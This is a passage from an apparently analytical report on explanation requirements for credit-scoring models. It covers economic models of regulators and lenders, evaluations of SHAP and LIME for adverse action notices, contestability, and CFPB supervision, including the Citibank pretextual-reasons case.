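where β_R contains the regulator's chosen weights and r_L is whatever remains of the lender's favourite model after subtracting the part that the explainer captures. The lender obeys completely on the explained part and does exactly as it likes with the rest. It doesn't need to lie. The explanation is a correct summary of the function, and the lender's own preferences survive in the part that the summary leaves out.

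One of the paper's examples is the home-equity line of credit, which lets people borrow against their houses. Having one may be a good sign in normal times and a bad one in a recession. A regulator worried about recessions would like lenders to count it against applicants, while lenders would like to count it in their favour. If the explainer covers only past defaults, the regulator can set precisely how much weight lenders give those defaults but has no influence over how they treat the credit line.

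### When simple models are the better rule

The regulator could instead allow only functions that she can read in full, meaning a weighted sum of a few inputs. She then controls everything, but loses whatever the other inputs would have contributed. The first theorem compares the two options. Write f_L for the lender's ideal scoring function and f_R for the regulator's. If they want different scores for the same applicants, complex models with an explainer on inputs S₁ are better for the regulator than simple models on inputs S₂ exactly when

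$$\min_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f_L(x)-f_R(x)-x_{S_1}'\beta)^2\big] \;<\; \min_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f_R(x)-x_{S_2}'\beta)^2\big]$$

The left side is the part of the regulator's disagreement with the lender that the explainer misses, and the right side is the part of her ideal model that a simple model misses. She should therefore insist on simple models only if the disagreement is harder to summarise than her ideal model.

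Suppose that 30% of applicants have a home-equity line, independently of whether they have defaulted before, and that the lender and the regulator agree on how much past defaults matter. The lender would add 4 points to the predicted repayment rate of anyone with a home-equity line. The regulator's loss is the square of the error in that effect, multiplied by 0.3 × 0.7.

| Effect the regulator wants | Simple model, past defaults only | Complex model, explainer on past defaults | Complex model, explainer on credit lines |
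|---|---|---|---|
| +3 points | 1.89 | 0.21 | 0 |
| −2 points | 0.84 | 7.56 | 0 |

In the first row, the lender and the regulator nearly agree about the credit line, so banning it wastes useful information. In the second, they disagree about its sign, and the regulator would rather ban it than let the lender use it freely. The last column does best in both rows because the explainer covers the input they disagree about.

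The second theorem generalises that column. The best list of inputs for the explainer is the one that best accounts for the disagreement:

$$S^* = \arg\min_{S}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f_L(x)-f_R(x)-x_S'\beta)^2\big]\Big]$$

The outer average is over the situations that the regulator thinks might arise. A general-purpose explainer picks the inputs that account for most of the score, usually past defaults in the example. If the regulator is concerned about the gap between groups, the targeted explainer picks the inputs that best predict which group someone belongs to, even if those inputs are weak predictors of default.

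The first theorem also covers a lender and regulator who want the same score for each applicant but care about different populations. A flexible model suits both because it can be accurate for everyone. A simple model has to give up accuracy on some applicants to gain it on others, so requiring one creates a conflict between the lender and regulator, even though the rule was meant to produce agreement. The theorem doesn't account for limited data, which can force even a flexible model to make this trade-off.

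### The three rules on real credit files

Blattner and colleagues tested these rules on their credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and about 20% of the sample belonged to a minority. Both the simple model and the explainers used five inputs. To calculate the approval gap, they assumed that the lender accepts anyone with a predicted repayment rate of at least 85%.

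| Rule | Mean squared error | Gap in average score (points) | Approval gap (points) | Regulator's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex model, no rule | 0.0934 | 10.1 | 4.55 | 0.125 |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 0.1103 | 6.2 | 1.79 | 0.130 |
| Simple model, regulator's choice | 0.1142 | 3.5 | 1.00 | 0.125 |
| Complex model, general-purpose explainer | 0.1025 | 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.117 |
| Complex model, targeted explainer | 0.1031 | 4.0 | 0.04 | 0.115 |

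The last column, calculated from their figures, is the error plus λ times the score gap. Here λ is about 0.31, the value implied by the difference between the lender's and the regulator's preferred complex models.

Both the lender and the regulator do better with either explainer than with the simple models. The lender gets better predictions, and the approval gap is smaller than under either simple model. The gap in average score is a little larger than under the simple model the regulator would design herself, but her total loss is still lower because the predictions are better. She does about as well when the lender faces no rule as she does with that simple model. Most of her improvement comes from having any explainer, and targeting it adds a little more.

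The general-purpose explainer mostly selected inputs about past repayment problems, such as the share of accounts ever delinquent. The targeted explainer included the applicant's average card limit and whether she pays off her cards in full, which are more closely related to past access to credit. Under the general-purpose explainer, the regulator's conditions cut the weight on past delinquency from 0.256 to 0.143.

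In a second application, the regulator cared only about errors in a recession, while the lender gave them 20% of the weight. Blattner and colleagues assumed that 50,000 recently rejected applicants would all default in a recession and all repay otherwise. The targeted explainer cut the error in a recession from 0.178 to 0.156, compared with 0.175 for the regulator's preferred simple model, but raised the error in normal times from 0.093 to 0.125. By the lender's weights, this outcome is better than the regulator's simple model but worse than a simple model the lender could choose. So the claim that everyone gains from complex models holds here only if a simplicity rule would let the regulator choose the model.

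The five-input model is also a weak benchmark for simple models. A linear regression with all 518 inputs had an error of 0.0959, so giving up boosted trees accounts for only about 15% of the increase from 0.0934 to 0.1103. The rest comes from giving up 513 inputs. A logistic regression whose only input was a commercial credit score had an error of 0.1031, the same as the complex model with the targeted explainer. That score itself summarises many inputs, but a good scorecard would probably still come much closer to the complex models than the five-input model does. Blattner and colleagues report that their results also hold with longer lists of inputs.

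Their regulator has much more power than an explanation duty gives anyone. She knows what the ideal model looks like, chooses the explainer and dictates its weights before the lender makes any decisions. An American notice lists the main reasons for one refusal and puts no limit on how heavily the model may weigh them. Like the general-purpose explainer, it focuses on what mattered most, but it lacks the constraint that accounted for most of the effect in the table. The results therefore support letting lenders keep complex models if a regulator inspects them, but they don't show that notices alone would be enough.

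### Whether simple models are fairer

In those credit files the simple model had a smaller approval gap than the unregulated complex one, and in Alcarva's data the logistic regression had a better ratio than the neural network. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) appears to prove the opposite. These findings can be reconciled with the theorem by looking carefully at what it covers.

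They imagine a lender ranking applicants from an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group D. Applicants with the same features are equally good risks whatever their group, but the ratio of A to D applicants rises as the features get better. They also assume that no two sets of applicants have exactly the same average quality by coincidence. A simple rule sorts people into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the others, then scores everyone in a cell at the cell's average quality. Dropping inputs does this, and so does a short decision tree. A points-based scorecard generally doesn't fit the definition, because it adds up points instead of averaging over cells.

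The first result is that for every simple rule there is another rule that does at least as well on both the average quality of the people approved and the share of them from group D, whatever the number of loans. For some number of loans, it does strictly better on both. A small example has 100 applicants in each group.

| Long history | No missed payments | Chance of repaying | Group A | Group D |
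|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 98% | 60 | 20 |
| Yes | No | 90% | 20 | 20 |
| No | Yes | 88% | 12 | 24 |
| No | No | 80% | 8 | 36 |

The lender has money for 80 loans. If it looks only at length of history, it chooses at random among the 120 people with long histories. On average, about 27 loans go to group D, and 95.3% of borrowers repay. If the lender instead approves the 20 people in group D who have both good features, then fills the remaining 60 places at random from the others with long histories, 32 loans go to group D and 95.6% of borrowers repay.

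A lender interested only in profit would instead use both inputs, ignore group membership and lend to the 80 people with both good features. Repayment would rise to 98%, and group D's share would fall to 20 loans. So the theorem guarantees that some more complicated rule is better for both purposes, but a lender might not build it. The better rule in the example also uses group membership, which would generally be illegal in American lending if the groups were races or sexes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that in other settings the groups might reflect geography or schooling, which decision-makers often consider openly.

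Their second result is more worrying for explanation duties. With both inputs, group membership adds nothing to the lender's prediction. Once the lender drops missed payments, it can predict better by marking down group D, because people with long histories repay 96% of the time on average in group A and only 94% in group D. The law may forbid the lender to use the group itself, but the same incentive applies to any acceptable input that tracks the group. A lender that simplified its model to make its letters clearer could therefore have a stronger reason to look for a proxy for group membership.

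### When a company gains from staying opaque

Blattner's lender exploits an explanation that the regulator designed. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, let the company decide how explainable its algorithm will be in the first place. It faces occasional audits and a fine if an audit catches misconduct. It chooses explainability x and a probability p of complying with the law to minimise

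$$C(x) + \Psi(x,p) + (1-p)\,m\,\eta(x)\,F$$

C is the cost of making the algorithm more or less explainable than it naturally is, including any loss of accuracy. Ψ is the cost of compliance, which falls as explainability rises because the company can find its own mistakes more easily. The last term is the expected fine, where m is the frequency of audits, η is the chance that an audit catches misconduct, and F is the fine.

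Explainability therefore helps the company police itself, and it may help the auditor too. Suppose there is a 20% chance of misconduct, the regulator audits half of all companies and the fine is $10 million. If audits of an opaque model catch 20% of misconduct, the expected fine is $200,000. If a clearer model raised that rate to 60%, the expected fine would be $600,000. All else equal, the company gains from the clearer model only if it cuts compliance costs by more than $400,000 plus the cost of switching.

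The threat of an audit always encourages companies to invest in explainability when explainability doesn't affect the audit. When it strongly affects audits and saves little on compliance, companies may deliberately make their algorithms harder to understand. In the extreme case where auditors can detect nothing in the existing model, the company invests in neither explainability nor compliance. Requiring companies to disclose how explainable their models are can also backfire, because a regulator may audit the clearest ones, where it is most likely to find something. The risk is greatest when fines are small.

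Lambin and Raizonville suggest a minimum standard of explainability for such cases. They also note that incentives would improve a lot if companies had to prove their innocence, since opacity would then hurt them. The CFPB's withdrawn 2022 circular took a step toward this by telling lenders to validate their explanations. Without that pressure, a lender can benefit from not checking too closely.

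### When mandatory explanations harm customers

The strongest theoretical case against a full-explanation mandate doesn't depend on accuracy at all. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, assume, citing Rudin, that explanations cost nothing in accuracy. They also assume that explanation software is free. Two companies sell an AI-based product, and a customer's benefit from one of them is

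$$u = V + \theta q - p - t(1-\xi)\,|x-e|$$

Here V is the product's basic value to her, q is its quality, θ is how much she cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is her annoyance at an explanation that doesn't fit her case. It depends on the distance between the kind of explanation she needs (x) and the kind the company offers (e), and it is zero when the explanation level ξ is 1 (full explanation).

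Explanations that suit different customers give the companies a way to avoid competing head-on. If the law makes both explain everything, that difference disappears and they compete harder on price. In some cases both would lose money and leave the market, and their customers would lose the product. If the companies use the same explanation method, the market has no stable outcome above

$$\xi = \frac{4}{9\beta t}$$

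where β measures how expensive quality is. With βt at 2/3, for instance, the regulator could require at most two-thirds of a full explanation.

The finding is less unfavourable to regulation than the title suggests. In the 2022 model, mandatory explanations generally make society better off if the regulator sets the right level. They do harm when the regulator demands full explanations where the market can't sustain them. In the published version, Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2025) included accuracy in the model and judged policies by consumers' gains alone. Flexible rules then did better than full transparency or no regulation. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where three of the four researchers work, they favour letting companies choose how much to explain.

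The 2022 model is hard to apply to refused borrowers. Every customer in it buys from one of the two companies, so nobody is turned down. Customers in the model also compare explanations before choosing, whereas few people choose a credit card based on how well the issuer explains rejections. The duties also require much less than ξ = 1, since an American lender can satisfy its duty with about four reasons.

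Partial explanations carry a different risk, which Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, analyse. People may act on an explanation and end up worse off. Take the additive surrogate from the earlier toy example and an applicant with high balances but a long history. According to the surrogate, clearing her balances would cut her risk from 15% to 9%, but in the real model it falls only from 14% to 10%. If the effort is worth it to her for a six-point improvement but not for four, the explanation has led her into a bad bargain. To rule this out whatever her costs, a surrogate f of the real model g must satisfy

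$$f(x_0)-f(x) \;\le\; g(x_0)-g(x)$$

for every change from her current position x₀ to a position x that would lower her real risk. In words, it must never exaggerate what a change would achieve. Vo and colleagues note that LIME and methods based on Shapley values don't guarantee this.

Their solution is for the lender to recommend a specific change and tell her what the real model would predict if she made it, which a counterfactual explanation can do. She can then weigh the true benefit against the effort and expense of the change, and the lender can keep its complex model without publishing it. The guarantee holds only if she considers no other changes and the lender still uses the same model when she comes back.

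## How well explanation tools find what drives a credit model

A lender that keeps a complex model and wants to explain its refusals honestly depends on software to work out which inputs drove each one. If the software picks the wrong inputs, the lender unintentionally gives the applicant a false reason. Lenders can't easily check for this, because when a model has hundreds of inputs, nobody has a list of the correct reasons to compare against.

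### The FinRegLab and Stanford evaluation

Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, found two ways to test such tools without knowing the correct answers in advance. Working with FinRegLab, they recruited seven technology companies: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Five took on the main task for adverse action notices, and Blattner and Spiess added four open-source versions. They first published the study in April 2022 and updated it in July 2023.

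All nine entries used either LIME, which approximates a model near one applicant with a simpler model, or SHAP, the most popular software for estimating Shapley values. They explained the same models, which predicted credit card default from American credit files. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 inputs, while an XGBoost model and a larger neural network used 652. The XGBoost model had an AUC of 0.871, compared with 0.820 for the logistic regression, so a lender would have had good reason to prefer the XGBoost model even though it is harder to explain.

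The researchers took 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk of default under the XGBoost model was above 10%, and treated them as refused. Each entry named four inputs as the drivers for each applicant. In the first test, the researchers looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on those four inputs. If the four inputs explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse this "nearest neighbour" too. In the second, a perturbation test, they tried to improve the four inputs and measured how far the predicted risk fell. For comparison, they ran both tests on four inputs picked at random.

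| Model and source of the four inputs | Neighbours approved | Average change in predicted risk (points) | Applicants approved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models, SHAP | 4% | −4 | 13% |
| Complex models, LIME | 28% | +1 | 3% |
| Complex models, random | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 9% | −7 | 9% |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 18% | −12 | 16% |
| Logistic regression, random | 27% | +1 | 2% |

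The SHAP rows cover the four entries that selected the inputs raising an applicant's risk the most. These entries did very well on the complex models in the first test, while LIME was only slightly better than chance. LIME did much better on the logistic regression, probably because a straight-line approximation suits a model that is close to a straight line. It also beat SHAP in the perturbation test on that model.

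The other two SHAP entries ranked inputs by the size of their effect, whether it helped or hurt the applicant. An input that counted strongly in her favour could therefore appear among the reasons for refusing her. On the complex models, 24% of neighbours were approved for the worse of these two entries, compared with 6% for the worst of the four in the table. A lender could make this mistake by choosing one setting badly in otherwise good software. Whether the software was commercial or open-source mattered much less.

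Even the best entry got only 15% of refused applicants approved in the perturbation test on the complex models. Some applicants were far above the 10% cutoff, and the models spread their weight over many overlapping inputs. If the researchers improved an applicant's record of payments 30 days late, her 60-day and 90-day records stayed bad. The nearest-neighbour test avoids this problem because someone who matches her on one of these inputs probably resembles her on the others.

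FinRegLab has since revised the perturbation test to deal with this. The lender takes all the inputs behind one reason, such as every measure of missed card payments, and replaces them with the values of a randomly chosen good applicant. The score should improve and the reason should drop down the list. The lender can also replace the inputs behind reasons left out of the letter, to see whether any would have improved the score more. This is a sensible check, but it isn't fully independent of the tool, because a Shapley value is an average over replacements of this kind.

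Both tests in the original study could only compare tools with each other and with chance, so they couldn't show that the four named inputs were the true top four. The credit bureau that supplied the data also required the researchers to hide some input names, so they could not test how lenders translate inputs into reason codes. An error in that translation could make a letter wrong even if the tool had identified the right inputs. Later that year, FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reported continuing debate over whether lenders can rely on these explanations as they would on what they know about a traditional model.

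### How often good tools agree

Blattner and Spiess also counted how many of the four drivers each pair of entries shared for the same applicant and model. On the logistic regression, pairs of the better SHAP entries shared 2.4 out of 4 on average. On the complex models they shared 1.8, and pairs of LIME entries shared 0.3. So two lenders with the same complex model and equally good tools could refuse the same applicant and give mostly different reasons.

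According to the study's summary, most of this disagreement disappears once related inputs are grouped together, but that depends heavily on the grouping. When the researchers grouped inputs by what they describe, such as loan balances or severe delinquency, agreement between the better SHAP entries rose only from 1.8 to 2.3. It reached 3.1 when they grouped by type of loan, but that scheme has just four categories, and a letter that gave only "credit card" as a reason would tell an applicant very little. The correlations support the summary a bit more. The average correlation between the drivers from two of these entries was 45 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 17 for random pairs of inputs, so some of the differing reasons were stand-ins for each other.

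More recent work has found disagreement even when the tool stays the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran a general-purpose version of SHAP five times on the same cases and found that the leading input sometimes changed. This version estimates Shapley values by sampling, so its results vary by chance. Comparing each case with more background data did not always reduce the disagreement, although on one diabetes dataset it practically vanished when the software used all the background data. A lender could get the same result each time by fixing the random numbers, but that wouldn't make the result more accurate.

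In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME ranked the inputs of a credit-risk model across all applicants. Eight inputs appeared in both top tens, but in very different orders. Home ownership ranked first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP. The paper warns that averaging the two rankings would not produce a consensus.

*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across different models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest inputs kept fairly stable ranks, while the ranks of the others varied more. The paper suggests that an input with a high but unstable rank may not be a suitable reason in an adverse action notice. If the pattern also holds for individual refusals, the first reason in a notice is probably more reliable than the third or fourth.

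Some of that variation comes from the models themselves. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models on 24 datasets and found that tree-based and linear models relied on systematically different inputs even when their predictions were identical. A faithful tool should report such differences. Blattner and Spiess make the same point about their own results, in which the drivers that the better SHAP entries named for the XGBoost model and the large neural network overlapped by only 30%.

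### Correlated inputs and interactions

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods and found a median correlation below 0.5 between their rankings. It argues that many such comparisons are unfair because the methods measure different things, so "it would be strange if they agreed." Before calling a disagreement real, an analyst should check that both methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and treat missing inputs the same way, and then measure the approximation error.

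How an explanation tool treats missing inputs matters when inputs are correlated. Suppose half of all applicants have high bank-card balances and high total balances, and the other half have low values of both. The model uses only bank-card balances and gives the first half a 20% risk of default and the second half 10%. An applicant with high balances is therefore five percentage points above the 15% average.

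The *interventional* version of the Shapley value replaces one balance and keeps the other fixed. It assigns all five points to bank-card balances, because changing total balances doesn't affect the prediction. The *conditional* version measures how much an analyst could improve the prediction by learning each balance. Since either balance reveals the other, each gets 2.5 points.

The American accuracy rule favours the interventional version here, since the model doesn't use total balances. But to calculate that version, the software must run the model on applicants who don't exist, such as someone with high bank-card balances and low total balances. In a model that uses both inputs, predictions for such people may be unreliable because the model wasn't trained on anyone like them.

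Interactions between inputs cause a different problem when lenders group their reasons. FinRegLab tells lenders they can add up the Shapley values of similar inputs. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that this sum generally differs from the value the group would get if the software treated it as a single input. Suppose a short credit history adds 1.5 points of risk by itself, and another 6 if the applicant has also missed payments on both bank cards and store cards. Missed payments otherwise add nothing.

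| Reason | Each input valued separately, then added up | Missed payments valued as one group |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 |
| Short history | 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 | 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 |

The first method puts missed payments first in the letter, and the second puts short history first. Both account for all 7.5 points, so a lender can't choose between them by checking that the numbers add up. Some lenders have begun to use Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value that keeps the members of a group together and would give the totals in the last column. But a lender still can't tell from a group's total which fact in the group to print. An applicant may do badly on a group of inputs about card use because she uses too much of her credit, has a high balance or has a low limit.

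### Why lenders gave up surrogate models

Some companies first tried to produce notices for machine learning models by building a linear "proxy" model and explaining it with methods they already knew. FinRegLab now says lenders should not use proxy models for notices, because they can't accurately measure how much each input mattered in the real model.

In the earlier example about credit lines, the real model predicted default risks of 9%, 5% and 13% for people with few, a moderate number and many lines. If an analyst treats these groups as three equal steps and fits a straight line, the proxy predicts 5.4%, 7.4% and 9.4%. The proxy correctly shows that risk generally rises with the number of lines. But the real model refuses someone with one line largely because she has so few, while the proxy counts this in her favour. A refusal letter based on the proxy would leave out the real reason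 and name something else.

LIME's local surrogate reduces this problem, but it can still be wrong when the real model's output curves or changes abruptly near the case being explained. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested LIME on a heart disease screening model simple enough for its exact input rankings to be read off directly. LIME's top ten inputs included only about six of the true top ten, and more samples did not fix this. The general-purpose version of SHAP put about 86% of pairs of inputs in the right order with 25 samples and 94% with 500. These rankings are for the whole model, and this isn't a credit model, but the result shows that LIME's errors didn't just reflect a different view of what an explanation should measure.

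A newer shortcut is to ask a language model to explain the credit model. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), GPT-4-turbo tried to name the four main drivers of an XGBoost model's decisions on 500 cases. Even with worked examples in its instructions, it got all four right in 3 cases and none right in 38, and averaged about 1.5 correct per case. Much stronger language models have come out since, so these results are weak evidence of how well the best current ones could do. A lender would still have to test their answers against the credit model, as with any other tool.

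### Faithful reasons that applicants can't use

A refused applicant may care more about what would change the decision than about what drove it. Blattner and Spiess asked six companies to find each refused applicant a realistic route to approval within a year, preferably with no more than four changes. On average, the suggested changes got 80% of applicants approved by the logistic regression but only 36% by the XGBoost model, even though the companies suggested an average of 62 changes per person for the XGBoost model. One company reached 98% on that model by suggesting an average of 235 changes, and over a quarter of those were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data.

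The inputs that drove a refusal were also a poor guide to what would reverse it. On both complex models, the typical applicant's four reasons shared just one input with the changes suggested to get her approved. For more than a third of applicants, the reasons and the suggested changes shared no inputs.

In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and colleagues (2024) measured this gap more directly. They trained models on three public lending datasets and listed the top four inputs from SHAP or LIME for each refused applicant. They then checked whether changing any one of those inputs, within limits such as keeping age fixed, could get the person approved. The table shows their results for XGBoost as shares of all refused applicants.

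| Dataset | No possible change would help | One input could be enough | SHAP listed such an input | LIME listed such an input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans | 53.1% | 25.3% | 17.7% | 6.8% |
| German loans | 11.8% | 68.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Credit | 11.5% | 76.0% | 56.7% | 58.2% |

On the FICO data, 82% of SHAP's lists contained no input that would have been enough by itself. Most of these failures came from the model and the applicants' circumstances, because about three-quarters of the applicants had no such input for any tool to find. SHAP listed at least one for 70% of the applicants who had one. On the German data, the tools were clearly at fault, since two-thirds of refused applicants had such an input and SHAP almost never listed one.

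Knowing the right input may not be enough either, because American notices don't have to say which way to change it or by how much. In a more detailed version of the third dataset, one applicant was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her at 66%, denied her at 55%, and approved her again below about 50%. Another applicant earned 4,100 a month, and the only change in income that would have led to approval was a drop of at least 581. A monotonic constraint would have ruled out both cases. Fewer than 7% of the lists from SHAP or LIME included an input that could get the applicant approved by itself, at any value past some threshold, by moving in the direction most people would expect.

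Cheon and colleagues propose ranking inputs by a *responsiveness score*, the share of possible changes to an input that would lead to approval:

$$\mu_j(x)=\Pr\big(f(x+a)=\text{approve}\mid a\in A_j(x)\big)$$

Here x is the applicant's current data, f is the lender's decision, and A_j(x) is the set of changes she could make to input j, including any effects on other inputs. In one of the paper's examples, a woman has three loans. Cutting them to two or to none would get her approved, but cutting them to one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always get her approved, so it scores 1. Her age scores 0 because she can't change it.

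They suggest that lenders use this score in place of SHAP or LIME. When a person's result can't change, the lender would withhold the usual explanation and alert developers or regulators. That would be risky under American law, because a lender has to disclose a past bankruptcy if it was a principal reason for a refusal, even though the applicant can do nothing about it for years. A lender could instead send the legally required reasons and add a separate list of changes that would help the applicant get approved. Two lists would also show the applicant that the main cause of her refusal may not be the best thing to change.

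### Reasons as evidence that a decision was wrong

Some applicants don't want to change anything because they think the lender made a mistake. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that popular explanation methods give these applicants very little they can use to challenge the decision. They examine counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors. Anchors finds a set of facts about a person that is enough to keep the decision the same.

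Suppose a counterfactual explanation tells a refused applicant that she would have been approved if she earned ten euros more a month. She may reasonably object that two people so alike should get the same decision. Even if she is right, the explanation shows only that the model is wrong about at least one of them, and the mistake could be approving the slightly richer person. The researchers prove similar results for the other two methods. For example, if LIME shows that asking for a bigger loan would improve her chances, the model's estimates are probably wrong for some applicants similar to her. But nearly every model makes some errors, and her own refusal may still be correct.

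They identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. One is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender's usual training process could have produced 100 models of similar accuracy, of which 70 would refuse the applicant and 30 would approve her. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. The lender's model might still be right, but she would have a serious argument that her refusal depended partly on luck. But to make that argument, she would need the lender to train the other models and tell her what they predicted.

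The second kind is an error in her data whose correction would reverse the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to see their data and try a limited number of alternative values in the model. The third is information the model never used, such as a student's handwritten drafts after software has flagged her essay as cheating. The researchers argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to such evidence. Their results are proofs and legal analysis, which don't show how often lenders would change their decisions.

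An ordinary list of reasons can be better than a counterfactual at exposing wrong data. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. If an applicant's file includes someone else's unpaid debt, she could receive a truthful counterfactual about lowering her card balances that doesn't mention the debt. A notice that lists an unpaid debt as a principal reason would lead her to the mistake.

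## What audits of explanations given to the public have found

A refused applicant can rarely check the explanation in her lender's letter, because she can't see the model and doesn't know what the lender told anyone else. Regulators and researchers have occasionally been able to check such explanations, either because a company had to open its files to them or because they had set up a test and already knew the right answer.

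The faults these audits found vary a lot in seriousness. Reasons can be missing, as when a bank won't explain a refusal, or vague, as when it sends every customer the same paragraph about credit scoring. They can also be specific but unvalidated, if the lender has never tested the method that picks them. Unvalidated reasons may still be right. An auditor can call a reason wrong only if she knows what drove the decision. To call it deliberately false, she also needs evidence of what the people who gave it knew.

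### Car loans and models with a thousand inputs

The nearest thing to an official audit of notices explaining machine learning decisions is in the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025). The agency's examiners had visited car lenders, some of which scored applicants with models that used more than a thousand inputs, many of them unusual in credit scoring.

When a refusal depended on the score, the lender had to choose a few reasons to put in the adverse action notice. The examiners found that the lenders had not validated their process for choosing these reasons, and so had not established that the reasons they sent out were accurate.

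The CFPB did not report that any of the reasons were false, but it may not have known, since it described no test in which examiners compared the letters with the model. The reasons were unvalidated. Some explanation tools do far better than others on complex models, and a lender that had never checked could have been using any of them. Nobody outside the CFPB can tell how many lenders were involved, because the agency keeps them anonymous and writes "institutions" even when a finding may concern only one.

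The thousand inputs are better evidence than the missing validation on whether the duty changes models. These lenders had to give refused applicants specific reasons, but they still kept any input that their own analysis found improved accuracy, without asking by how much. A developer who worried about defending each input in a letter would presumably have been pickier. This counts against the idea that notices disciplined these lenders, though they might have used even more inputs without the requirement.

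The examiners told the lenders to test and validate the methods they used to identify principal reasons. The lenders rewrote their policies and sent in validation reports, which the examiners were still reviewing when the CFPB published its findings. The CFPB did not mention any instruction to simplify a model to make it easier to explain.

The instructions that concerned the models themselves came from discrimination law. The car lenders had to review how each input related to creditworthiness and whether it might stand in for race, sex or another protected characteristic. They also had to check whether less discriminatory models would meet their needs.

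At credit card lenders, the examination teams used open-source software to build alternative models with the same type of algorithm as the lender's. For most of the models they reviewed, they found alternatives that seemed to meaningfully reduce racial and ethnic disparities while predicting about as well. This is a strong example for people who want regulators to test decisions instead of reading reasons. With the same access, an examiner could also test a reason stated in a letter by changing the inputs behind it and rerunning the model.

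### Supervision after January 2025

The CFPB based its demand for validation on the 2022 circular, which it withdrew four months after publishing these findings. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, and a lender that uses a thousand inputs probably can't be confident of doing so without testing.

Examinations are confidential, so outsiders can't find out what happened to the validation reports. It seems unlikely that anyone followed them up. In its *Semi-Annual Report October 2024 December 2025*, the CFPB reported closing nearly 1,500 supervisory actions, 76% of the total, and most of its open examinations.

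The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that the CFPB closed every open examination and investigation that relied on disparate impact, the theory behind the effects test that Regulation B no longer contains. Much of the criticism of the car lenders' inputs relied on that theory, though the criticism that they had not validated their reasons did not. The part of the examination most likely to change a model was therefore also the part most exposed to the new policy.

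Adverse action notices are still on the CFPB's agenda. According to Cooley's *Key Fair Lending Updates From the Fed’s 2025 Interagency Webinar*, the fair lending examination priorities the agency listed at a 2025 webinar included "systemic failures to provide applicants with legally required adverse action notices". That wording might not cover a lender that sends every applicant a notice with the wrong reasons, unless the examiner treats a false notice as a missing one. The list also included lenders' systems for detecting their own violations, which would let an examiner ask about validation.

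In August 2026 the CFPB revised its examination procedures. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) reports that they still contain a module on risks from models but no longer refer to disparate impact. It is unclear how often examiners will use that module. Ncontracts (2026), which sells compliance software, describes a sharp cut in CFPB examinations. PYMNTS's *CFPB Adopts ‘Lighter Touch’ Bank Supervision Amid Funding Battle* (2026) reports that lenders are finding the remaining examinations easier to pass. In a statement for examiners to read aloud at the start of each visit, the CFPB (2025) promised to concentrate in 2026 on "pressing threats to consumers", particularly service members and veterans.

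Banks' other regulators, except the Federal Reserve, also changed their approach to fair lending examinations in 2026. According to Ncontracts, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation now examines a well-rated bank with less than $350 million in assets about once every six years. A bank could introduce and retire a model between examinations.

The public record has shrunk as well. Berry (2026) reported that the CFPB had quietly removed more than a decade of guidance and records from its website (*In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports*). According to Ncontracts, the agency removed thousands of pages, including all the *Supervisory Highlights* reports. Examiners' findings are otherwise secret, so these anonymous summaries were one of the few ways outsiders could learn what was wrong with lenders' notices.

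### False reasons at Citibank

The clearest case of deliberately false reasons involved human decisions. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) against Citibank, employees who manually reviewed applications for store-branded credit cards often refused people whose surnames ended in -ian or -yan, especially those living around Glendale, California. The employees assumed these applicants were Armenian Americans and suspected they would run up debts and disappear. The practice lasted from at least 2015 through 2021. Citibank accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

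It is illegal to refuse someone credit because of national origin, so the staff could not give the real reason in a letter. In 2016 one employee who had refused an applicant for this reason asked a colleague to "gimme some reasons I can use", and the colleague suggested several. Two years later another employee asked a manager by email how to record the reasons, because the bank couldn't tell customers that it was refusing them for living in Glendale.

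Messages like these allowed the CFPB to call the reasons pretexts rather than mistakes. There might have been many more such messages if supervisors hadn't told staff not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines. Employees also had a personal motive to comply, because failing to spot and refuse such an applicant could affect their performance rating and pay.

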